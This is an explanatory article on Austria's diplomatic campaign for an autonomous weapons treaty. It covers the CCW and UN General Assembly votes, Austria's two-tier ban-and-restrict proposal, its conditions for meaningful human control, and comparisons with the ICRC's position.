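# Austria's Foreign Ministry and its diplomacy for an autonomous weapons treaty

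## Why did Austria take up autonomous weapons?

Austria's Federal Ministry for European and International Affairs (the Foreign Ministry, or BMEIA in German) leads a diplomatic effort for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ministry wants states to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. The effort has had its present form since 2018 and takes place in Geneva, New York and Vienna. As of early December 2026, there is no treaty. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave government experts two more years to write an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding.

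An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. Austria used nearly those words in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. The definition covers a drone that circles over an area, matches its sensor data against a stored profile of a tank and dives without an operator confirming the target. It does not cover a drone that a pilot steers onto a tank by video link. The usual term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Austria leaves out "lethal" because international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict) protects civilians against injury as well as death. Existing law does not forbid these weapons as a class. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German Bundestag's research service, found that they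 pose central challenges to humanitarian law but do not violate international law in principle.

States mostly discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. It has 128 member states. They include all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of campaign groups, noted. The members meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every fifth year, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. National delegations work through the legal, military and technical questions in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, Reuters (2026) reported, and the GGE's latest mandate was its first to run for three years. It required a report to the Review Conference at the end of 2026,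 as the group's Dutch chair explained in the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a text that all the others accept. Kronen Zeitung's *Großmächte torpedieren Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) counted 128 countries at the November 2026 talks, and Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the four states blocking binding rules.

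In New York, disarmament and international security go to the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members. It debates each autumn and then votes on draft resolutions, which go on to the full Assembly. On 6 November 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Those five objections would have blocked the text in Geneva. But unlike a CCW protocol, which binds the states that join it, a General Assembly resolution creates no treaty obligations.

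### From a call for talks to a call for a treaty

Austria first called for international discussion of artificial intelligence in weapons in 2013, according to International Relations Review's *Austria in the 21st Century Oppenheimer Moment*, which does not identify the occasion. For some years afterwards, Austria did not demand a ban. In March 2018, Stop Killer Robots listed 22 states that backed one, most of them in Latin America and Africa. The list did not include Austria or any other member of the European Union.

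At the GGE's April 2018 session, Austria and the African Group joined the states in favour of a legally binding prohibition, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*. Later that year, Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a joint paper to the GGE's second session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7, a proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument on the "Legal, Humanitarian and Ethical concerns" that autonomous weapons pose. The three states had not yet drafted a treaty. Under CCW practice, members must first agree to begin negotiations, and in August Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 6* urged them to do so.

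The Foreign Ministry had sought a weapons treaty through the CCW before. In 2006, Austria and five partners submitted a *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* on cluster munitions, and the title of the 2018 paper follows that one almost word for word. The 2018 title adds legal and ethical concerns to the humanitarian ones in the earlier title, perhaps because cluster munitions had left a long record of casualties and autonomous weapons had not.

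The CCW members did not grant the mandate. In September 2021 the Foreign Ministry held a conference in Vienna on safeguarding human control over autonomous weapons. In October 2022 it delivered a joint statement on the subject to the First Committee on behalf of 70 states, a little over a third of the UN's membership. Opponents could not veto the statement because it did not decide anything.

Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat most closely associated with the campaign, later explained the reasons for working in New York as well as Geneva. In an April 2026 speech to Asian and Pacific officials, published by the law blog Opinio Juris in its *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, he pointed out that many countries do not belong to the CCW. He added that the GGE concentrates on humanitarian law and so leaves out arms proliferation, human rights and the effects on peace and security.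 He did not want to abandon Geneva, and hoped that the GGE's text would become the basis for negotiations.

### Why Austria in particular

Austria's official case begins with the fear that people will lose control over the use of force while still bearing its consequences. In its 2024 submission, Austria argued that present law applies fully to autonomous weapons but is not developed enough to deal with them. If the people who authorise an attack cannot explain or predict what the weapon will do, it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible. Austria also warned of an arms race, a lower threshold for war and armed groups acquiring the weapons. Kmentt argued, in terms that suit a small country, that every state will face the consequences even though only a few are developing these weapons, because they will sell at fairly low prices and spread easily. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Russia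 and the United States say existing law is sufficient.

Many governments share these worries without campaigning internationally about them, so the arguments alone do not explain Austria's role. Neutrality is part of the explanation. Austria has been permanently neutral under its constitutional law since 1955, meaning it joins no military alliances and allows no foreign bases. International Relations Review places the autonomous weapons campaign in a line of Austrian arms control work that includes the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the nuclear ban treaty. A neutral government can press for a prohibition without first getting the agreement of allies who may want the weapon. Neutrality probably makes the campaign easier for Austria, but it cannot explain the timing, because Austria had been neutral for more than sixty years before it backed a ban in 2018. It is evidently not a requirement either,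 since Belgium, a NATO member, was among the states that joined Austria in tabling the first UN resolution on the subject in 2023.

Austria also benefits from having Vienna, the seat of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The body preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty is there too, as European Forum Alpbach's *Alexander Kmentt* mentions, and so is the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, whose fifteenth anniversary in March 2026 is covered in Vindobona's *BMEIA Federal Ministry for Europe Integration and Foreign Affairs*. The Finance Ministry (BMF) budget paper for 2027, *Untergliederung 12 Äußeres*, lists actively hosting such organisations among the Foreign Ministry's core tasks, under the aim of strengthening the multilateral order. The paper also allots the ministry 1,269 posts at home and abroad. A service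 of that size cannot lead on many subjects, but in disarmament it has specialists and a venue. None of the bodies in Vienna negotiates on autonomous weapons, though, so the city offers the campaign only experience and standing.

When Kmentt began running the autonomous weapons campaign in 2021, he had already helped to bring about a treaty that the most heavily armed states did not want. He joined the ministry in 1994, served at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva from 2000 to 2004, and worked for the test-ban organisation from 2006 to 2011, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025). He then headed the ministry's disarmament department from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2021. During his first term he organised the December 2014 Vienna conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and European Leadership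 Network's *Alexander Kmentt* describes him as one of the architects of the nuclear ban treaty that followed.

In December 2025 Kmentt became Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, where the CCW meets. George-Wilhelm Gallhofer succeeded him as disarmament director. Gallhofer was deputy director when he spoke for Austria in the First Committee on 17 October (Austria, 2025), and director by the time he spoke at the Review Conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Austria, 2026).

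### Agreement across parties, and a dispute over a law at home

The campaign has also continued under foreign ministers from different parties. Karin Kneissl, nominated by the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ), was foreign minister when Austria backed a ban in 2018. Alexander Schallenberg of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP) held the office from 2019 to March 2025, apart from a short spell as chancellor in late 2021. He took up the subject personally, insisting that the decision over life and death "remains in the hands of humans and not of machines". The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, named Schallenberg and the ministry its Arms Control Person of the Year for 2024, according to Vindobona's *Arms Control*. The award recognised their work on autonomous weapons, including a large conference in Vienna that April.

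On 17 April 2024, twelve days before that conference opened, parliament adopted an all-party motion, 3923/A(E), urging the government to keep working for the negotiation and adoption of a legally binding instrument. Such motions express parliament's wishes to the government and do not create law. But this one let the Foreign Ministry tell other states that the policy would outlast the cabinet, and Austria cited the motion in its submission to the UN.

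A new coalition of the ÖVP, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the liberal party NEOS took office on 3 March 2025, with Beate Meinl-Reisinger of NEOS as foreign minister. A day later, Kmentt told a meeting on the nuclear ban treaty, on Austria's behalf, that the new government's programme put strong emphasis on peace and security (Austria, 2025). That phrase is general, and the motions in parliament are better evidence of where the parties stand on autonomous weapons.

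Meinl-Reisinger has since taken up the cause in public, calling for clear international rules on autonomous weapons in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026. APA's *Meinl-Reisinger fordert in UNO-Rede regelbasierte Ordnung* (2026) summarised the speech as a defence of international law. Because she referred to the Terminator films, Associated Press' *Small bites from the UN* (2026) included the passage on autonomous weapons, and the Austrian tabloid Heute gave it a headline. Al Bayan's *النمسا تدعو إلى صياغة قواعد دولية تنظم استخدام الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026), from the United Arab Emirates, reported that she supported UN Secretary-General António Guterres' call to draft an instrument.

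On 30 November 2026, days after the Geneva conference, the foreign affairs committee of the National Council (the lower house) passed a new motion by the three coalition parties, 1063/A(E). The vote was unanimous, according to Parliament's account, *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (APA-OTS, 2026). The committee asked the foreign minister to keep working, above all in the UN, for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over critical functions such as choosing targets and using force. It also asked her to seek an international legal framework for all other autonomous weapons and a common position among EU states.

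The parties disagreed about whether Austria should pass its own ban. The opposition Greens tabled a separate motion that also demanded a comprehensive national ban on fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and that select and attack human targets by themselves. Gudrun Kugler of the ÖVP replied that the coalition in effect shared all the Greens' core demands but had reservations about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens countered that Austria needs a national ban to argue credibly for an international one. His impression was that resistance to such a law came from a single section of the Defence Ministry, but APA-OTS does not name the section or include a reply from the ministry.

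Stögmüller has a point about consistency, since Austria is asking other states to give up weapons that its own law would still allow it to acquire. But a national ban might not help in Geneva, because the United States and Russia object to a new treaty on the grounds that existing law is sufficient, and an Austrian statute would not change that. Drafting the ban might be more useful, because it would show whether a legislature can turn a phrase like "operate unpredictably" into a rule that a defence ministry can apply when it buys equipment.

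Reifberger, speaking for the FPÖ, said his party could vote for both motions. He also wanted Austria to concentrate on a few core themes in the UN Security Council and to make the ban one of them. Meinl-Reisinger answered that she already regarded it as a core theme of Austrian foreign policy.

Austria was still a candidate for the UN Security Council when Kmentt promised in April 2026 that disarmament would shape its work there. It won the seat on 3 June with 131 votes, behind Portugal's 134 and ahead of Germany's 104 (ABC News, *Portugal and Austria defeat Germany for seats on the UN Security Council*, 2026). It last served in 2009 and 2010 (Bossniak, *Österreich für 2027 und 2028 in UN-Sicherheitsrat gewählt*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry said the election ended a 15-year campaign. Austria did all its work on autonomous weapons during those years, and a cause with large majorities in the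 General Assembly is unlikely to have hurt a candidate that needed votes there, although this is an inference from the dates. In recommendations published by Globale Verantwortung (2026), four Austrian humanitarian organisations, including Caritas and the Austrian Red Cross, have already asked the government to use the seat to advance a binding instrument. Once its term begins on 1 January 2027, Austria will be able to raise the subject in the Council, but Russia and the United States can veto any resolution it proposes.

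## What would the treaty Austria wants prohibit and allow?

Austria's plan, known as the two-tier approach, would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but it is so far only an outline. Andreas Bilgeri, a disarmament expert at Austria's mission in Geneva, wrote in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that states would have to negotiate the details.

This outline comes mainly from Austria's 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General and its *Revised working paper* (2023) for the GGE. Reaching Critical Will lists another Austrian paper for the group in 2024 (*Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2024) but none in 2025 (*Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). Austria's *Working paper* (2025) for the November 2025 CCW meeting dealt with other new technologies, but Austria (2025) explained its position on autonomous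 weapons at length at UN consultations in New York that May.

### The two bans

Austria would ban autonomous weapons with effects that "cannot be adequately explained, predicted or sufficiently controlled". In its 2023 paper, it tied this ban to three conditions for human control, and it would apparently prohibit any system that cannot meet even one of the three.

Austria would also ban systems that select and attack people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". It adds a reference to "the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience", wording from the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague Convention of 1899. Under the clause, people in war keep the protection of custom, humanity and conscience even where no treaty covers their case.

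### What counts as meaningful human control

Austria's three conditions apply to the people who authorise an attack. First, they must understand the system well enough to know what will make it apply force, including what could set it off by mistake, and be able to trace the result back to a human being. Second, they must assess where and when they will use it. Third, they must limit how long it operates, how large an area it covers and how many times it can strike, enough to judge the outcome beforehand. In 2024 Austria added limits on the types of target.

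Each condition depends on the one before. Suppose a weapon reacts to the heat of large engines. A commander who knows this can ask whether buses or tractors use the roads in the area. If they run only by day, the commander can end the mission before dawn. Under the 2023 paper, users must also be able to adjust, interrupt or switch off a weapon that would otherwise keep operating outside the situation they assessed. The operator must judge the foreseeable effects morally as well as legally.

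The same conditions determine which weapons the treaty would ban and how armed forces could use the rest. It would ban weapons that can never meet the conditions and allow the others only in attacks where their users meet them.

A system that learns may behave differently after its users have studied it, so Austria wants states to keep reviewing a weapon through research, development, purchase and use, and to include machine learning and the underlying datasets in the review. Article 36 of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Austria said in May 2025 that these checks come only after design and testing, and that legal requirements should shape a weapon from the start. It left open how much a system can change before it needs a new legal review, and how much a system may learn during an operation.

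Austria would add rules on the quality and integrity of data, including synthetic data, and on preventing algorithmic bias, which could make a weapon less reliable or put marginalised groups at greater risk. It wants armed forces to train personnel at every level and to guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's proposals without thinking. It also insists that nominal human input must not be used to get around the treaty. A soldier who approves every proposed target without examining it would presumably not count as a human in control.

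### Three illustrations

Austria has not published a list of legal and illegal weapons. The three cases below are illustrations, and the verdicts are inferences from Austria's wording.

**A ship's anti-missile gun.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to develop the law of war, counts close-in defensive guns as autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says people supervise these guns and can cancel or suspend an attack. Austria's rules would very probably allow one on the open sea, where the crew knows what triggers it and few civilians are nearby. A crowded strait is less clear, since a civilian aircraft might come within range. The answer is also less clear when an attack is too fast for the operator to make a real decision. Austria warns that the speed militaries want can prevent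 meaningful human control.

A **loitering munition that seeks radars** circles over an area until it detects a military radar, then dives onto it. The treaty Austria wants would probably allow users to send this weapon for half an hour over a stretch of front that civilians have left. It would probably prohibit sending it for six hours over a region with several towns, because the users cannot judge in advance who will be near the radar it finds. Austria gives no figures for time or distance, which leaves many missions between these two open to argument.

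It is also unclear whether Austria would accept a munition that nobody can recall. A state might argue that a short battery life is as good as an off switch. The ICRC is more definite, proposing in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* that a weapon without a usable off switch must have a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, plus a backup that deactivates it.

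A drone that picks out people by sensor profile would probably fail in a town on context alone. A fighter who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and Austria doubts that a machine can recognise such changes without meaningful human control. The drone is harder to judge in a military zone closed to civilians. If its users there could somehow meet all three conditions, it would be illegal only if attacking people in this way violates their dignity. Austria has called it "highly questionable" to reduce humans to data points, so it would probably say that it does. But a government that wanted the drone could accept Austria's wording and disagree.

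### Austria and the ICRC on targeting people

The ICRC would ban the drone in every setting. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposed prohibiting systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, and systems whose target profiles represent people. An engineer can check a design against that rule without having to define dignity. However, the rule would not protect a tank's crew from a weapon that recognises tanks, because that weapon's target profile describes a vehicle.

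The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. It expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. It also argues that, however accurate the weapons are, killing by a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. Earlier treaties on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines likewise gave people more protection than objects.

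Austria makes several of the same arguments, but in May 2025 it kept the words about dignity in its proposed ban. At the same meeting it called for more detailed "rules and limits" on anti-personnel systems, which could allow some of them to remain legal. Austria has not explained the qualification. It may want wording that more governments can accept, but each government could then decide for itself what dignity requires.

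Austria and the ICRC take similar positions on unpredictable weapons, and neither wants to ban autonomous weapons as a class, a point the ICRC makes explicitly in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). For weapons that remain legal, both would set similar limits on time, place and number of strikes, but the ICRC is more specific about targets. It would allow only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and military radars. A warship remains a military object, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying soldiers can lose that status before the weapon strikes. Austria asks for limits on target types without specifying which types.

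The GGE's draft of July 2026 included neither the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people nor its proposed limit on targets, and the ICRC asked states to add both. The ICRC still sought the ban after the November Review Conference. In a blog post on 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), it called for states to return to a specific prohibition on anti-personnel systems.

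### Why drop "lethal" and add other bodies of law?

Austria's legal objection to the word "lethal" is that it leaves out injuries. The word could also create a loophole, because a manufacturer might describe a weapon that maims people or destroys equipment as non-lethal. Even so, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, still characterises a "lethal autonomous weapon system", and Austria's own UN resolutions have "lethal" in their title. Austria prefers to define the weapons by what they do, whatever technology they use. It also favours a broad definition that could cover weapons whose components are in different places, such as a drone system with its sensors on one aircraft and its explosives on another.

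Police and border guards could use autonomous weapons in peacetime, when humanitarian law does not apply. Human rights law applies in both peace and war, and Austria argues that an unreliable weapon could violate it by taking life arbitrarily. If nobody is responsible for a death, the victim's family may also lose its right to an effective remedy.

International criminal law raises a related problem. A conviction usually requires proof that the accused had the necessary knowledge or intent, which is difficult to establish if the commander did not know what the weapon would attack. Austria fears that some people would use autonomous weapons in order to spread the blame. It has identified these gaps but has not said how to close them. In New York it asked other delegations which human rights concerns would remain if the CCW agreed a two-tier instrument, and how to deal with criminal responsibility.

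### The main objections

Austria accepts part of the Russian and American argument that existing law is enough. It agrees that humanitarian law already forbids any weapon that cannot comply with it, and says that weapons with uncontrollable effects would violate that law. Its opponents can therefore argue that if these weapons are already illegal, a new ban adds little.

Austria replies that the law was written for people, and that states have not agreed on how to apply it to algorithms. The GGE's discussions showed that states understand "control" and "predictability" quite differently. A legal review also depends on how specific the rules are, so two governments could test the same weapon against the same general principle and reach opposite results. Austria points out that many disarmament treaties apply humanitarian law to particular weapons, and that the CCW works this way.

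This is a good argument for more detailed rules, but it does not show that they have to be binding. Eleven states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, submitted draft articles to the GGE in 2025 with prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" humanitarian law. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the rules should be binding and whether they should go beyond existing law. Bilgeri argued in Ethik und Militär that non-binding rules would not stop states from pushing the boundaries further. Austria most clearly goes beyond existing law in seeking a ban on targeting people in ways that violate dignity.

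Another complaint is that "meaningful human control" is too vague to be law. Austria concedes that states need to specify how to achieve control, and it tries to do so with its three conditions. These set out what a commander must find out and limit, but they use words such as "adequate" and "sufficient", so two armies could set very different time limits for the radar-seeking munition. The ICRC says that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the treaty does not name it as a requirement. Negotiators could then argue about concrete limits instead of a definition.

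The third objection is that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Russia told the First Committee on 6 November 2025 that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). Austria accepts that some uses of AI could protect civilians, but doubts that a weapon can determine from statistical probabilities whether a particular person is protected. Bilgeri also rejects a purely utilitarian view of the question. The ICRC adds that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians.

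The ICRC's observation is a reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it does not show what effect autonomy itself has. A precise weapon can still do great harm if commanders choose their targets badly. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, Austria would have to rely more on its arguments about dignity and accountability. The objection matters less for weapons aimed at objects, because Austria would allow those that people can control.

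### Other efforts on military AI

Austria supports several broader initiatives on military AI alongside its push for a treaty. One is REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that began in The Hague in February 2023 and continued in Seoul in September 2024. Another is the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text. In 2024 Austria called both processes "complementary and valuable". It values them as steps towards binding rules, and in May 2025 it told the UN that it supported them because they create momentum for regulating autonomous weapons.

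The Netherlands and South Korea have taken the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly. Their 2025 resolution proposed three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, with no fixed end point. The First Committee adopted it on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Austria was not among them and very probably voted in favour, given that Belarus and Iran had announced two of the five abstentions.

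The United States supported a similar resolution in 2024, but a year later it objected that even this resolution could lead to centralised global control of AI. This change makes it harder for Austria to rely on voluntary efforts to lead to a treaty.

On the same day, the committee passed a resolution on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It calls on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of these weapons. Klare reports that both the United States and Russia opposed it. The published totals do not show how Austria voted, and with so many abstentions they are a poor basis for a guess, though its nuclear disarmament policy makes a vote in favour plausible.

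## What have Austria's UN resolutions and its 2024 Vienna conference achieved?

The UN General Assembly passed Austrian-led resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each by a very large majority. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another. The 2023 resolution led to a report by the UN Secretary-General, and the 2024 resolution led to two days of talks in New York. None of the first three resolutions started negotiations on a treaty.

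### Why Austria went to New York

A few major military powers have repeatedly blocked treaty negotiations in the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024). In the General Assembly, they can vote against a resolution but cannot veto it, and more than 60 states outside the CCW can also vote.

The resolutions also take up subjects that the GGE mostly leaves out. The UN General Assembly's draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed that humanitarian law, human rights law and international criminal law all apply to autonomous weapons. In the First Committee, 140 states voted for that paragraph, none voted against it and 9 abstained. The vote makes it harder to argue that human rights law is irrelevant to autonomous weapons, though it does not settle what that law requires of them.

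Russia objected from the start. When it explained its vote in November 2023, it said the text sought to undermine what states had created under the CCW (United Nations, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). Austria and its partners have tried to meet this objection by presenting each resolution as support for the work in Geneva, which probably won them votes but also limited what they could ask for.

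### The four resolutions

Austria introduced the first resolution with a cross-regional group of states. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) lists 43 co-sponsors, including Austria. The others included Costa Rica, Mexico, Trinidad and Tobago, Cabo Verde, Sierra Leone, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Kiribati, and European states such as Germany, Italy, Norway and Switzerland.

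The table gives votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Resolution | Main request or result | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) |
| 79/62 (2024) | Consultations in New York | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) |
| 80/57 (2025) | Call on CCW members to complete the GGE's elements | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) |
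| 2026 resolution | — | 163 in favour (October) | — |

Support for Austria's resolutions was near its peak at the first vote and has mostly held since. In all six complete votes, between 90 and 93 per cent of the states that took part voted yes. The number of yes votes in the committee fell from 2023 to 2025, but fewer states voted there in 2025, and the plenary figures do not show the same decline.

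In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry on autonomous weapons and the role of humans in the use of force. Austria wrote its 2024 submission for the resulting UN report. Many governments and organisations complained in their submissions that the GGE had made no notable progress after years of talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The Assembly also made autonomous weapons a separate item on its agenda for the following year. It has renewed that item since, so Austria has had a chance to make proposals every autumn.

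On 17 November 2023, sixteen days after the committee vote on the resolution, the CCW members agreed in Geneva that the GGE should formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the vote put some pressure on them.

In 2024 Austria's supporters wanted more than the two days of informal consultations they got. A small number of highly militarised states demanded changes that greatly narrowed the resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The final text required the consultations to take place "in full complementarity" with the GGE and to support its mandate. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) nevertheless welcomed the consultations as a new forum under UN auspices.

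The consultations took place in New York in May 2025 and were open to every UN member and observer state, as well as the ICRC, campaigners, researchers and companies. Delegates could discuss ethics and human rights at more length than in Geneva. But only 96 states attended, so at least 70 of the 166 that had voted for the resolution stayed away. Voting for a meeting takes little effort, but a small mission needs someone with the time and knowledge to take part in one.

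Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots asked for another meeting in New York and a resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The 2025 resolution included neither. It encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" without setting a place or date, and called on the CCW members to work towards completing the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations".

The references to the Secretary-General also became milder. In 2024 the Assembly noted his repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them, and added his remark that the work in the CCW was moving in the right direction. The change from "conclude" to "commence" partly reflects timing, since negotiations had not yet begun. The added remark made it easier for governments to argue that the Geneva talks needed more time.

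In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Austria very probably led this resolution too, since it had tabled the previous three and its foreign minister had raised autonomous weapons in her speech to the Assembly a few weeks earlier. The plenary voted at the start of December in both 2024 and 2025, so its 2026 vote was due at about the same time.

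### What does a yes vote commit a state to?

Assembly resolutions mostly serve to build consensus, as Computer Weekly points out, so a yes vote does not commit a state even to negotiating a treaty. Votes on individual paragraphs are therefore a better guide to what governments want. In 2025 the United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on the resolution, as Reaching Critical Will records, and the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs.

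The paragraph on completing the GGE's elements and on future negotiations received 135 votes in favour in the committee, 21 fewer than the whole resolution. Five states opposed it and 13 abstained. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that India, Japan and South Korea abstained on this paragraph but voted for the whole resolution. Part of the difference arose because several states, including Kenya and Rwanda, voted on the whole text but not on any of the individual paragraphs.

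A vote for the resolution does not always mean support for binding rules, as India's record shows. India voted against the resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted for it in 2025, but a year later Heute named it as one of four states blocking binding rules in Geneva. India may not have changed its position in between, because in 2025 it had already declined to support the paragraph on future negotiations.

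The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. In the 2025 text, it supported the paragraph on a "comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach" but opposed the one on future negotiations and the one keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda. It was also the only state to vote against the paragraph that noted the New York consultations with appreciation. The United States had never supported a treaty, but its change of vote was still a loss for Austria, because American support for the earlier resolutions had made it easier for US allies to vote yes.

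Israel abstained in 2023, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). It abstained again in 2024 and voted no in 2025. Argentina voted yes in 2024 but abstained in 2025, when it also opposed the paragraph on future negotiations. Russia voted no every time. Three years of resolutions have not changed China's position, but because it has abstained each time, it still has room to join a later process.

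In November 2026, halfway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That was 65 fewer than voted for the resolution in New York a month earlier. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the CCW has far fewer members than the General Assembly, but 98 is the better estimate of how many governments have publicly asked for the treaty Austria wants.

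### The split within the EU

Five of Austria's EU partners, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, abstained in the December 2024 plenary vote, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. Ukraine also abstained. All five EU states border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, and they may not want to limit weapons that could help them hold off a larger army. All but Romania announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which fits this explanation. Finland fits it less well, because it has a long border with Russia and is also leaving the mine treaty, but voted for Austria's resolution in 2025.

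By the committee vote of November 2025, the split seemed to have almost closed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted yes, and Poland was the only EU member to abstain. The resolution was less demanding than the one before, however, since it set up no new talks in New York, and the votes on single paragraphs show that the governments still disagreed:

| Paragraph of the 2025 resolution | Latvia, Lithuania and Romania | Poland |
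|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument | Abstained | Abstained |
| Appreciation of the New York consultations | Abstained | Abstained |
| Completing the GGE's elements, with a view to future negotiations | Abstained | Yes |
| Keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda | Yes | Abstained |

Poland apparently objected mainly to the General Assembly's involvement and was willing to let the work continue in Geneva. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania accepted another debate in New York but would not endorse the step towards negotiations. Estonia supported all four paragraphs. Austria therefore has to make a different case to Poland than to Latvia, Lithuania and Romania.

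A wider problem is that the resolution has lost most of its co-sponsors in the EU and NATO. By a count of the lists that Stop Killer Robots published after each committee vote, 15 EU members, including Austria, co-sponsored it in 2023. Six did so in 2024 and four in 2025: Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands co-sponsored it only in 2023, though they continued to vote for it. The number of co-sponsors from NATO fell from 15 to 3 and then to 1, Belgium. Brazil joined in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela in 2025. The group behind the resolution is still cross-regional, but it has become less European and has lost most of the governments with close military ties to the United States.

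This helps to explain why the Austrian parliamentary motion of 30 November 2026, reported by APA-OTS, calls for a common EU position. EU foreign policy decisions normally need unanimity, so Austria faces much the same obstacle in Brussels as in Geneva. A common position backing the GGE's text would probably be easier to reach than one backing negotiations in New York, but it would not settle what the EU should do if the Geneva talks fail.

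### The 2024 Vienna conference

While Austria was gathering votes in New York, governments in several regions held their own conferences. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023, and Luxembourg held a conference that April. Trinidad and Tobago hosted Caribbean governments in September 2023, the Philippines held a meeting for the Indo-Pacific in December, and Sierra Leone hosted West African states in April 2024. The Latin American, Caribbean and West African meetings ended with calls for a binding instrument. All five hosts co-sponsored the first UN resolution, and all except Luxembourg were still co-sponsors in 2025. The regional meetings let governments with few arms control specialists work out a position among neighbours, and made it harder to dismiss the campaign as a European project.

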